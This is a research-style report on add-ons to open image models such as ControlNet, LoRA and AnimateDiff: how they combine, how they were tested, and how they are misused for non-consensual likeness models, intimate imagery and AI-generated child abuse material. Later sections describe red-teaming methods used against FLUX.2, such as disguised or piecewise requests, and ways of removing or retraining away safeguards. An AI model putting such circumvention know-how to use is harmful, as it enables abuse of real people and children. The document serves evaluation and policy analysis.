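The dates are less predictable than they look in the table. Step1X-Edit, an open editor, came out two months before Kontext. The order was even reversed for depth maps, where Stability AI released its own depth version of Stable Diffusion 2 before ControlNet appeared.

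Closed products may also explain the pattern. Brooks and colleagues note that DALL-E 2 could already fill in masked areas and make variations of a picture in 2022. Batifol and colleagues discuss GPT-Image-1, which came out before Kontext, as a rival. Developers may have added editing because competitors had it or because users plainly wanted it, and might have done so even without InstructPix2Pix. In that case, add-ons could still be useful for forecasting, as early signs of demand.

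Three successes chosen in hindsight also cannot show how often such a forecast would be right. A proper test would list the popular add-ons of 2023 and count how many of their functions developers had built into models by 2026. It would also count the new functions that no add-on had offered first. For example, rendering legible text was a known weakness of Stable Diffusion and became a main selling point of Qwen-Image, but nothing about ControlNet, IP-Adapter or InstructPix2Pix suggested that it would.

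Built-in functions did not always match the best add-ons. In the test by Xu and colleagues, Kontext preserved faces less well than the specialised adapters, and Black Forest Labs promised only approximate control of pose and layout in FLUX.2. ComfyUI Wiki's *Qwen-Image Family* still lists community-made ControlNets and LoRAs for Qwen-Image. Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 Image Klein in two versions, a fast one for immediate use and another for fine-tuning.

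## What happens when add-ons are combined?

With Stable Diffusion, a user can take the pose from a ControlNet, the subject from a reference picture and the painting style from a LoRA, all in one image, even if nobody trained the three to work together. This is possible because all three leave the base model's weights fixed and add something to its calculation. ControlNet adds its output to signals inside the U-Net, IP-Adapter adds a second attention result to the first, and a LoRA adds a small change to the weights. With several ControlNets and several LoRAs, the model computes

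$$h' = h + \sum_i c_i, \qquad W' = W + \sum_j s_j B_j A_j$$

where $h$ is a signal inside the U-Net, $c_i$ is the output of ControlNet number $i$, and $s_j$ is the strength the user chose for LoRA number $j$. A sum can have any number of terms, so add-ons for the same base model will usually load and run together.

They may still not produce the right picture. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out that LoRAs add up linearly in the weights, but their combined effect is nonlinear because the network has many layers. Two layers are enough to show this. Suppose the first multiplies its input $x$ by $w_1$ and the second multiplies the result by $w_2$. One add-on changes $w_1$ by $a$, and another changes $w_2$ by $b$:

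$$(w_1+a)(w_2+b)\,x = w_1w_2x + a\,w_2x + b\,w_1x + ab\,x$$

The last term appears only when both add-ons are active, so neither maker could have seen it when training one alone. If the input and both weights are 1 and both changes are 0.1, the last term is 0.01, and the combination behaves almost like a simple sum. If both changes are 1 instead, the term is as large as either add-on's own effect.

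### Controls, reference pictures and custom models

Zhang and colleagues controlled one picture with both a depth map and a pose skeleton by adding together the outputs of two ControlNets, with no extra weighting. They also attached ControlNets, without retraining them, to Comic Diffusion and Protogen 3.4, two community models based on Stable Diffusion. This worked because the community models kept Stable Diffusion's arrangement of layers.

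Ye and colleagues did the same with IP-Adapter on three models that other people had fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5. With an anime model, the output kept the content of the reference picture and was in anime style. IP-Adapter also worked on the older version 1.4 and together with ControlNet and T2I-Adapter, but Ye and colleagues report that models fully fine-tuned to take a picture as the prompt are often incompatible with ControlNet. Both papers show sample pictures of these combinations but give no scores, so it is unclear how often the combinations fail.

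### Fewer steps with LCM-LoRA

Some add-ons change how the model runs instead of what it draws. An ordinary diffusion model produces a picture through dozens of small steps, while a consistency model learns to predict the finished picture from any point on that path. Training penalises the network if two neighbouring points on the same path lead to different finished pictures.

Luo, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *LCM-LoRA*, stored the result of this training as a LoRA. For SDXL it has 197 million parameters, about 6 per cent of the full model's 3.5 billion. They called it an "acceleration vector" and added it to LoRAs that other people had trained on painting styles:

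$$\tau = 0.8\,\tau_{\text{style}} + 1.0\,\tau_{\text{LCM}}$$

Here $\tau$ stands for the LoRA parameters. The combined model drew in the chosen style in very few steps, with no further training.

*SDXL in 4 steps with Latent Consistency LoRAs* (2023) reports a reduction from the usual 25 to 50 steps to between 4 and 8. On an RTX 3090, a picture took about 1 second instead of 7. NVIDIA reports that using 4 steps instead of 50 is about nine times faster, with some loss of image quality. Luo and colleagues show example pictures but no quality scores, so the size of that loss is uncertain.

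### Moving pictures with AnimateDiff

In *AnimateDiff*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) extended Stable Diffusion to generate video, which it could not do before. They froze version 1.5 and inserted a motion module, which they trained on a large collection of videos. The image layers process each frame separately, then the motion module uses attention to compare the same position across all the frames, so each frame can depend on the others. Like ControlNet's zero convolutions, the module's last layers start at zero.

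The training videos looked worse than the images used to train Stable Diffusion, and many had watermarks. Guo and colleagues therefore first trained a separate LoRA on single frames to learn these flaws. They kept it in place while training the motion module and could remove it when generating videos.

A user can insert the finished module into personalised models made from the same base. *AnimateZero* (2023), a later paper on video generation, describes this as replacing the original image weights with community versions. To test the module, Guo and colleagues animated personalised models from Civitai and asked people to rank the clips against those from two other methods. In the table, the best possible average is 3 and the worst is 1.

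| Method | Match to prompt | Match to the personalised model's style | Smooth motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text2Video-Zero | 1.620 | 2.620 | 1.560 |
| Tune-a-Video | 2.180 | 1.100 | 1.615 |
| AnimateDiff | 2.210 | 2.280 | 2.825 |

AnimateDiff was clearly the smoothest, and this is the most secure result because both human ratings and CLIP scores support it. People thought Text2Video-Zero kept the style better, but AnimateDiff had the highest CLIP score for style. It had the lowest CLIP score for matching the prompt, 31.39 against 35.98 for Tune-a-Video.

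The module could itself take add-ons. Guo and colleagues trained small LoRAs, each about 30 megabytes, for camera movements such as zooming. Each needed 20 to 50 reference videos and one or two hours of training, and quality fell sharply with only five videos. Two of these LoRAs could be added together to zoom and roll at once. The researchers also guided a clip with a sequence of depth maps, using a ControlNet designed for still pictures.

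### When LoRAs interfere

LoRAs that teach subjects are harder to combine. In *SSR-Merge*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained LoRAs for ten subjects on FLUX.1 and merged up to nine of them into the model. They prompted the merged model for one subject at a time and used DINOv2 to measure how closely the result resembled the real subject. The last column shows their own method, SSR-Merge.

| LoRAs merged | Likeness, plain sum | Likeness, SSR-Merge |
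|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.744 | 0.744 |
| 3 | 0.581 | 0.734 |
| 5 | 0.494 | 0.706 |
| 7 | 0.517 | 0.687 |
| 9 | 0.536 | 0.671 |

The prompt did not mention the other subjects, but their LoRAs still changed the picture. A corgi, for example, turned into something like a husky. SSR-Merge avoids much of this by placing a matrix $R$ between the stacked LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$ and choosing it to minimise

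$$\sum_k \lVert B R A\,x_k - B_k A_k\,x_k \rVert^2$$

Here $x_k$ is the input to a layer when the prompt names subject $k$. The merged add-on should produce the same output from it as that subject's LoRA would alone. If $R$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the result is the plain sum. Merging nine LoRAs this way took 34 seconds.

Getting two subjects into the same picture is harder still. In *MORE*, Xia (2026) trained LoRAs for 20 pets and objects on FLUX.1 and counted how often both requested subjects appeared. Without any LoRA, FLUX.1 drew both in 26.7 per cent of 120 pictures, though it could only draw a generic cat or toy. With the two matching LoRAs added together, the figure was 1.7 per cent, a drop of 25 percentage points, even though each LoRA was meant to improve its own subject.

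Xia attributes the failure to the fact that a LoRA's weight change applies to every part of the picture, so the two identities interfere with each other everywhere. One subject disappears, the two fuse, or the picture splits into a collage. A depth map and a pose skeleton combine more easily, perhaps because each gives separate instructions for each position and both can describe the same scene.

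Wei and colleagues had far better results with plain addition. Each of their pictures was supposed to show two to four subjects, and all the requested subjects appeared in 76 per cent of them. SSR-Merge raised this to 91 per cent. The two tests differ in ways that could explain much of the gap. Xia's LoRAs all used the same trigger word, which Xia calls typical of community collections, while Wei and colleagues gave each subject its own. Xia also required each subject to have a separate area of the picture and counted collages as failures. Wei and colleagues took the best match for each subject separately, so one hybrid object could count as two subjects.

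Xia's own method, MORE, kept both subjects in 94.2 per cent of pictures with ten LoRAs merged and 78.3 per cent with 20. It limits each subject's part of the merged LoRA to one region of the picture during the first 30 per cent of the steps, and steers attention so that each region follows the right words. With three subjects, it raised the success rate from 0 to 69.2 per cent. The user has to say where each subject goes. When the program set the positions instead, the rates for two subjects fell to 70.0 and 55.0 per cent.

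Adding the LoRAs together hardly ever produced images with two subjects. MORE later produced such images more often from the same files, without training the LoRAs further. A failed combination is therefore weak evidence that the LoRAs can never work together.

Style LoRAs can interfere too. *FREE-Switch* (2026) found that LoRAs from different sources vary widely in the size of their weight changes, so users have to adjust each LoRA's strength carefully. It also found that small errors build up over the denoising steps. *NP-LoRA* (2025) combines a subject LoRA with a style LoRA, assuming that the two may overlap, and provides a setting that trades the subject's likeness against the style.

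### Moving add-ons to another model

An add-on can also fail because the model underneath has changed. In *CCM*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) took ControlNets trained on a diffusion model and attached them to a fast consistency model. The pictures still followed the general layout, but fine details drifted and many pictures looked unrealistic. When filling in a masked area, the model also changed things outside it.

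Training a new ControlNet directly on the consistency model gave better pictures but took about 160 GPU days (3,840 GPU hours) for each type of control. Zhang and colleagues' original edge version took 600 GPU hours, although it produced smaller pictures. Sharing one small adapter among several old ControlNets took less computing. Xiao and colleagues trained the adapter on five types of control, and it also improved two others. They judged picture quality by eye throughout. The loss is not inevitable, since Hugging Face's *Latent Consistency Model (LCM) LoRA* page includes an example that combines LCM-LoRA with an edge-map adapter in four steps.

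An add-on made for one model family usually cannot run on another. Hugging Face's *latent consistency models loras* page therefore offers separate files for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, each compatible with "any fine-tune" of its base. SSD-1B, a smaller model derived from SDXL, needs a third file.

### How many combinations are there?

Suppose people have made 10 control adapters, 100 style LoRAs and 1,000 subject LoRAs for one base model. (The numbers are invented.) They have made

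$$10 + 100 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}110$$

files, but a user who picks one of each kind can choose from

$$10 \times 100 \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

combinations. One more control adapter adds a single file and 100,000 combinations.

A million combinations of add-ons provide far fewer than a million distinct capabilities. Drawing one dog in watercolour and another in ink uses the same ability on different material. Many styles will be near-duplicates, and the base model can already draw some of them from a prompt. Other combinations will fail because the add-ons interfere with each other. If each of the three kinds of add-on counts as one ability, there are only seven sets: three single abilities, three pairs and one set of all three. That count is too low, because a depth map and a pose skeleton do different things despite falling under the same kind, but it is closer to what an evaluator needs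 to know.

Testing each file alone can still overestimate or underestimate what the files do together. Xia's LoRAs show how add-ons for single subjects can fail as a pair. AnimateDiff shows that a combination can also do more than either file alone. Its motion module, tested on the base model, would produce clips of generic people and animals, while a subject LoRA would produce still pictures of one individual. A user who loaded both could get a video of that individual.

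Testing everything is impractical. At one second per picture, a single picture of each of the million combinations would take about 12 days on one graphics card. Ruiz and colleagues used 100 pictures per subject to test DreamBooth, and at that rate the job would take more than three years. A random sample is much cheaper. If a problem affects a share $p$ of combinations and always shows up when tested, the chance that $n$ random combinations all miss it is

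$$(1-p)^n$$

An evaluator who tests 300 randomly chosen combinations has about a 5 per cent chance of missing a problem that affects 1 per cent of all combinations, and a 97 per cent chance of missing one that affects one in 10,000. Random sampling can find common problems, but an evaluator has to look for rare ones deliberately, for example by pairing every motion module with add-ons that reproduce a person's likeness.

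## How widely were add-ons used, and for what?

Civitai alone held 221,304 adapters and 9,948 complete models on 19 January 2025, according to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025). The paper's records went back to November 2022, when the site opened, and included 40.6 million pictures. Civitai has since banned models of real people, so its current total will be different.

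Many add-ons never appear in such counts. Civitai reported that people trained 446,000 LoRAs on its site in 2024, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025). That is about twice the number of adapters on the site the following January, so at least about half of the LoRAs trained there in 2024 were missing from the public count.

Hugging Face is larger but less specialised. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that it hosted over 1.2 million models for all purposes, including more than 50,000 text-to-image models. FLUX.1 had over 3,000 variants there about five months after its release, almost 1,000 of them tagged as LoRAs.

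### From research papers to downloads

Textual Inversion and LoRA began as research code, which was hard to use without programming skills. According to Wagner and Cetinic, two programs with graphical interfaces, Stable Diffusion WebUI (2022) and ComfyUI (2023), opened personalisation to people without advanced technical skills. Another program, kohya_ss, offered a graphical interface for training LoRAs.

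Civitai gave these users a place to find and share files. Model makers add tags to help others find their work. The record attached to a picture can list the model, adapters, settings and random seed that produced it, so a visitor who likes the picture can download the same files and start from the same settings.

The training tools also influenced what adapters learned. Every training picture needs a caption, which most people use a program to write. Wagner and Cetinic identified the captioning system for about 11,000 of the most downloaded items on Civitai. More than 70 per cent used one based on Danbooru, an anime picture site whose tags include many sexual terms but few for nature or art history. Only 14 per cent used CLIP Interrogator, which writes ordinary sentences and has no explicit sexual terms in its vocabulary. People applied the anime tags to photographs too, and 42.6 per cent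 of adapters depicting real people contained them.

Popular derivative models could behave quite differently from their base models. Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded complete models the one-word prompts "woman" and "man", with the same settings and starting noise. The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL showed a similar but weaker bias. Some of the ten models specialised in adult content, which explains part of the difference. Still, people had downloaded the most popular of the ten over 1.5 million times. Testing only the base models would have understated the bias in the pictures these users got.

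### Art, design and other uses

Anime was the most common theme on Civitai, and roughly 30 per cent of models were tagged "anime". The busiest cluster of tags involved characters from series such as *Dragon Ball*, *One Piece* and *Gundam*, along with games and visual novels. Fan art can raise copyright questions, but depicting fictional characters does not violate a real person's privacy.

Professional use is harder to count. Hawkins and colleagues mention architecture, animation, education and advertising, but they are describing text-to-image models in general, including closed ones such as DALL-E and Midjourney. Research use is easier to document because researchers name the models they tested in their papers. AnimateDiff and InstantID, for example, both report tests with models from Civitai.

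Hawkins and colleagues labelled a sample of models by hand, which gives a rough idea of the proportions. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name. After removing copies and rarely used models, they had 15,349 left, and on Civitai they kept only LoRAs. They used names and descriptions to judge whether each was a likeness model, one made to depict an identifiable person. They separately labelled models whose names advertised sexual content.

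| Purpose | Stable Diffusion | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness of a real person | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Sexual content | 411 (4%) | 208 (5%) |
| Both of the above | 127 (1%) | 130 (3%) |
| Neither | 9,897 (90%) | 3,009 (69%) |
| All models in the sample | 10,991 | 4,358 |

Most models in both families had neither label. Some of them may still have been intended for abuse, since makers can hide a model's purpose behind a harmless name. But the table is good evidence that most shared add-ons were not openly made for sexual content or for depicting real people.

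Civitai sorts pictures into five content ratings, and the share rated above the mildest level rose from 41 per cent in January 2023 to 80 per cent in December 2024. The pornographic share may have been much lower, because the second level includes revealing clothing and violence. Automatic classifiers also wrongly flag pictures of women more often than pictures of men. A sexual picture of an invented adult is not non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which depicts a real person who has not consented.

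Civitai users could also post "bounties", requests for someone else to make something. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn authorities stepping in* describes a study that found most bounties were for a LoRA rather than a finished picture, and more than half were for sexually explicit content.

### Models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues counted likeness models across Civitai by collecting the record of every model tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 models with 14.9 million downloads in total, an average of about 430 each. Eighty per cent also had a LoRA tag. In the hand-labelled sample, 96 per cent of the roughly 2,080 likeness models depicted women.

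Many of the people depicted were not celebrities in the usual sense. More than 1,000 of the models had a tag referring to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. A small group of users made many of the models. One account uploaded 975, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders shared only one.

These figures measure the supply of likeness models, not of NCII. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, so they inferred sexual intent from how makers described their models. The tag "sexy" appeared on 14.5 per cent of the Civitai models and "nude" on only 0.2 per cent. Civitai allowed likeness models at the time but banned sexual pictures of real people, so makers had a reason to avoid explicit tags. Some likeness models may have had harmless uses or been made with the person's permission, but none of the Hugging Face descriptions the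 researchers examined mentioned consent.

Wagner and Cetinic reached almost the same number by counting adapters that were flagged in Civitai's records as imitating a real person. They found 33,804, about 15 per cent of the total. The other study used the "Celebrity" tag, which came from the people who uploaded the models. The two counts differ by 2 per cent, which makes a large error unlikely, though both depend on Civitai's data. The agreement is also reassuring because Hawkins was working at Google DeepMind, which develops closed image models, during the research.

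Wagner and Cetinic counted 16,078 names of people depicted, after merging models of the same person and removing unclear cases. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, and adult performers came second among women. These details are less reliable because the researchers used a language model to guess each person's profession.

Downloads are a poor measure of use. A person who downloads a model may never open it, or may make thousands of pictures with it. Other people use websites that run a model for them, which doesn't add to the download count. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate by the research company Graphika that 34 providers of synthetic intimate imagery had over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. The estimate doesn't show how many of those visitors made a picture or which models the services ran.

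### The rise after FLUX.1

Uploads of likeness models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Likeness models also made up a growing share of the FLUX LoRAs in the hand-labelled sample over those months, reaching 44.3 per cent in December.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that FLUX.1 encouraged this by producing better pictures and making LoRA training more efficient. Better pictures are a plausible reason, but the efficiency argument is weaker because people were already training small LoRAs for Stable Diffusion on consumer graphics cards in early 2023.

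The timing alone does not show that FLUX.1 caused the rise. Some makers may have been replacing their Stable Diffusion LoRAs, which do not work with FLUX.1, and a second LoRA of the same person raises the count without adding anyone new. A better test would compare how many people first became the subject of a LoRA before and after August 2024.

The 44.3 per cent figure also depends on the sample, which included only LoRAs with "Flux" in their names and at least 250 downloads. A model uploaded in December had little time to reach 250 downloads, so the figure describes LoRAs that became popular quickly. The share among all FLUX LoRAs could be higher or lower. Over the whole period, likeness models made up 35 per cent of the FLUX LoRAs in the Civitai sample but only 21 per cent of downloads.

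### AI-generated child sexual abuse material

Neither study measured child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which people usually share in more restricted places. The most regular figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and works to remove such material online. Its *Charity urges for 'zero tolerance' of 'dangerous' AI child sexual abuse* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14 per cent more than in 2024.

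Video accounts for the whole increase. The IWF found 3,440 AI videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before (IWF, *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine' adding to 'dangerous' record levels*, 2026). If the yearly totals are comparable, the number of still images must have fallen in 2025, from about 7,000 to about 4,500. It then rose sharply, with the IWF finding 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026).

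These figures count what the IWF finds, so they also depend on what the public reports and where analysts look. Analysts find it increasingly difficult to tell synthetic pictures from photographs (Desmarais, 2026, *Infinite violations AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery report finds*), so they may record some AI pictures as real.

The totals include material from any AI tool, open or closed, so they don't measure how much came from open models. Civitai provides more direct evidence. Hawkins and colleagues report that the site blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making CSAM and removed about five to ten models a month. People were therefore adapting downloadable models for this purpose, but the number of models is a poor guide to the number of images.

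Kamachee and colleagues conclude that a small number of open-weight models, mainly Stable Diffusion and FLUX, drove the growth of AI-generated intimate imagery, including CSAM. They found no evidence that people had used the closed DALL-E 2 at scale to make such images of particular people. For video, they searched Civitai and an archive of its models. Wan 2.x, a family of open-weight video models from Alibaba, accounted for 62 per cent of the results associated with sexual content and 41 per cent of the rest. The search covered sexual content in general, so it is only indirect evidence about CSAM. Open models clearly contribute to the problem, but their share of the IWF's totals is unknown.

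Reports from children are rising too. In the first half of 2026, children in the UK submitted 420 reports to a service called Report Remove about sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of these images may come from ordinary editing software.

### Civitai's ban and the reposted models

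As a smaller first step in 2025, Civitai responded to pressure from payment processors by stopping people from earning money from content showing real people and making that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Wagner and Cetinic noted that all the likeness adapters remained available after this change.

In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people. It cited pressure from payment processors and new rules in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow to the*. The models had already disappeared when 404 Media searched the site. Biometric Update reports that Civitai's payment processor suspended its service around the same time. Another sharing site, Tensor.Art, temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models for the same reason,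 according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

Civitai's users began organising an archive before the ban and then reposted over 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 15 per cent of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. The ban probably made likeness models harder for casual users to find, but it could not remove copies from people's computers.

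Hugging Face's rules already prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents. In July 2025, journalists sent the company links to models they had found on its site. It removed some but not all of them and had not banned the most active uploaders by 24 July, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Kamachee and colleagues' later search also used a separate website that archives Civitai models to evade moderation.

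By 2026, concern had spread to image editors that people could use on Hugging Face without downloading anything. The company hosts web applications called Spaces, where visitors can run a model in their browser. In June and July, researchers tested nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), using a picture of an AI-generated person to avoid harming anyone. Seven of the models produced an undressed version after one simple request. Only 3 per cent of the Spaces in the audit showed any sign of checking the pictures they produced.

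AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces, which recorded requests but made no pictures. They received 1,081 requests in one week, of which 73 per cent were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 per cent, or about 650, were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Nearly 7 per cent of the sexual requests involved a minor, according to a letter to Hugging Face from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). The results show that some people were looking for sexualised images of people on an ordinary model-sharing site, but one week on a few test applications cannot show what most of Hugging Face's visitors do.

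The 30 July letter asked what checks Hugging Face had made before an image-editing Space became public. Such checks appear technically feasible, because in August AI Forensics demonstrated a prototype that automatically found Spaces capable of producing non-consensual intimate images. They would also catch tools, such as face adapters, that don't need a LoRA of the person depicted.

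## What did evaluations before release test, and what did they miss?

Developers of open models run pre-release evaluations to test a model's abilities and risks before they publish its weights, and so before anyone has built an add-on for it. The tests for Stable Diffusion in 2022 and FLUX.2 in 2025 differed greatly, but both examined the model as its developer had built it.

### Stable Diffusion's release tests

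The CompVis model card reports one evaluation, which compared four successive versions of the model. The developers generated images from 10,000 random COCO captions at eight guidance strengths, from 1.5 to 8, and scored the images for quality and for how well they matched the captions. If they ran every version on every caption at every strength, the test used 320,000 images.

The evaluation tested only whether further training had made the model better at generating images that match their captions. COCO captions describe ordinary scenes with common objects, so the scores are little evidence of what the model would generate for someone who wanted a harmful picture.

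The card discusses bias but does not measure it. The training captions were mainly in English, and CompVis warned that the model often treats white and Western cultures as the default. The card's list of misuses came from the card for DALL-E Mini, a smaller open model. The list includes impersonating people without their consent, but the developers did not test how well anyone could do this. The list also includes sexual content without the consent of "the people who might see it", which protects viewers but not the person in the picture.

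The developers relied mainly on the bundled safety checker to catch explicit pictures. They acknowledged that the training data contained adult material and that the model needed further safety measures before anyone used it in a product. According to a copy of the version 1.4 model card, DeepInfra's *Stable Diffusion v1 4*, the checker compares finished pictures with a fixed set of unwanted concepts. Anyone running the weights could leave the checker out. Users could also remove the protections added in a July 2023 update, which was meant to block the worst content, or keep using an older version, according to a later review, Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion*.

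### What HEIM added in 2023

*Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023), from Stanford University and several partners, introduced a much broader benchmark called HEIM and reported results for 26 models available by July 2023. HEIM tested models after their release, but it is a good record of what researchers then thought a thorough test should include.

HEIM evaluates image models on 12 aspects, including picture quality, how well pictures match their prompts, bias, toxicity, originality, reasoning and performance in languages other than English. It has 62 sets of prompts, and at least five people rated each picture in the human evaluations. By the researchers' count, earlier work had covered only 11 per cent of the possible pairings of the models and aspects in HEIM.

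In the toxicity test, Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate pictures for more than 10 per cent of a set of non-toxic prompts, while three other models, including DALL-E Mini, each did so for less than 1 per cent. Testing with COCO captions could not have revealed this problem. The prompt collection did not exist in August 2022, but Stable Diffusion's developers could have written a smaller one.

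HEIM also casts doubt on the automatic scores that developers relied on. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between FID and people's ratings of photorealism, and of 0.42 between the CLIP score and their ratings of how well a picture matched its prompt, where 1 would be full agreement.

Some of the 26 entries were add-ons to Stable Diffusion. Promptist uses a language model to rewrite the user's prompt, while Dreamlike Photoreal and Openjourney are versions of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on photographs and art. The table shows each model's win rate, which is the chance that it beats another model picked at random from the test. Higher is better in every column, so a high toxicity score means few inappropriate pictures.

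| Model | Match to prompt | Photorealism | Aesthetics | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.691 | 0.88 | 0.667 | 0.00 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Promptist | 0.589 | 0.04 | 0.883 | 0.12 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.531 | 0.72 | 0.197 | 0.04 |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 0.851 | 0.96 | 0.843 | 0.44 |
| Openjourney | 0.617 | 0.08 | 0.837 | 0.28 |

The first two rows compare the same weights with and without an add-on. Promptist made the pictures more attractive but much less like photographs. Dreamlike Photoreal beat both versions of Stable Diffusion in all four columns, but its win rate for skin-tone bias was 0, compared with 0.48 for version 1.4 and 0.64 for version 1.5. An evaluation of the base model alone would not have shown these gains and losses.

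These figures are rough because a small difference in score can decide many comparisons. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 are closely related, but their win rates for aesthetics are 0.667 and 0.197. Lee and colleagues also treated the derivative models as separate entries. They list fine-tuning as one way to adapt a model but mostly tested plain prompts, so HEIM does not measure how much adaptation could change a given model.

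Every HEIM task starts from text, with no reference photographs, pose skeletons or pictures to edit. On one set of prompts testing position and counting, the best model, DALL-E 2, reached only 47.2 per cent accuracy. ControlNet had already been public for months and let users control layout in a way that HEIM did not cover.

HEIM includes prompts about 100 famous historical figures and counts a good match as evidence of the model's knowledge of the world. The same ability would be a risk for a private person, but HEIM doesn't test for that.

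### How Black Forest Labs tested FLUX.2

Black Forest Labs commissioned an outside company, Cinder, to test five open-weight FLUX.2 models specifically for abuse by attacking them before their release. One was FLUX.2 [dev], and the other four were smaller models called [klein], with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (February 2026) describes the tests.

Cinder used about 3,800 prompts to test for NCII and CSAM. Some were only text, and others included one or more pictures. The testers asked for prohibited content directly, disguised their requests, or tried to assemble a prohibited picture from parts that were harmless by themselves. When they uploaded pictures, they tried to alter the person shown or combine several people.

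Human reviewers classified the results. For NCII, they considered whether the person shown was undressed and still identifiable from the prompt, the uploaded picture or general knowledge. For possible CSAM, they used criteria based on legal definitions. They also noted how the model avoided a violation, for example by ignoring the request or cropping the picture, and Black Forest Labs used these notes to adjust its safety training.

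The same tests on earlier versions of the models showed that this training had cut violations by between 77 and 98 per cent. Cinder also tested rival open models, including some developed or funded by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many violations as other popular open models, and the [klein] models had the fewest of all.

This comparison was meant to help estimate marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools allow. It influenced the decision to publish. According to the card for FLUX.2 [dev], Black Forest Labs approved the model after a final outside test with about 2,800 prompts.

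The tests were a large advance on those of 2022, and the tenfold difference is big enough to take seriously even though the company commissioned the work and published the results itself. However, the published chart gives each model's violation rate only relative to that of the worst model, Hunyuan Image 3.0, so it does not show how often each model failed. A model with a tenth of Hunyuan's rate would have failed on 5 per cent of prompts if Hunyuan failed on 50 per cent, but on 0.5 per cent if Hunyuan failed on 5 per cent. Some rivals also accepted only text or only image prompts, and Cinder tested them on that kind alone, so the overall rates do not always cover the same mix of attacks.

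A low rate also protects less when users can keep trying. For example, if each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent. A hosted service can notice someone making 100 attempts and block the account, but no service monitors a model running on a home computer.

Black Forest Labs says ordinary moderation can remove nearly all the remaining violations. The FLUX.2 [dev] licence requires users to run filters or review the results by hand, and the company may check known deployers at random. These measures should work with businesses that want to keep their licence, but people making illegal pictures in private have little reason to comply.

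### The limit that Black Forest Labs acknowledged

The company wrote that its evaluation "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", and gave fine-tuning and LoRAs as examples of such modification. The 77 to 98 per cent reduction therefore applies to the weights as released and does not measure how many violations a user could bring back by training the model further.

Black Forest Labs nevertheless expects its safeguards to give some protection. It filtered nude and pornographic pictures out of the training data, then trained the model to suppress certain concepts. The company expects that restoring the missing abilities would take more skill, data and computing power than with other models. It also expects Hugging Face and Civitai to keep improving their moderation, which would make harmful LoRAs harder to find.

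The argument about training data is plausible, since a model trained on few pictures of something has more to learn. But the company gives no figure for the extra effort, and a safeguard that adds one hour to an attacker's work is very different from one that adds a thousand. The argument about moderation is weaker because Civitai's users reposted thousands of banned likeness models on Hugging Face in 2025, and moderators have little to look for in a face adapter that doesn't name a particular person.

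Black Forest Labs released the two 4-billion-parameter models under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use and modification, and the larger ones under a non-commercial licence. The [klein] models did best in Cinder's tests, but smaller models also generally take less memory and computing to fine-tune. The models that are easiest to run at home are therefore likely to take the least memory and computing to modify, which the evaluation did not measure.

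### Why the law limits direct tests

A tester who gets a model to generate CSAM has made an illegal image. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that UK developers who create and possess such material can be criminally liable, even if they were testing a model's safety. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) adds that companies are also either barred from testing for NCII and extreme pornography or face serious legal risk if they do. As a result, developers cannot fully check whether their safeguards work. Black Forest Labs does not describe the legal arrangements for Cinder's tests.

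The British government proposed a scheme for authorised testers in November 2025. Its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, includes the necessary powers, according to SHLA's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a government minister, the Secretary of State, create a legal defence for people whom the minister has authorised to test technology. They can investigate whether someone made or adapted a tool to create prohibited material, or whether a tool could be used that way. This wording seems broad enough to cover a base model, a LoRA and the two together, so the scheme could allow the tests that Black Forest Labs did not run on modified models.

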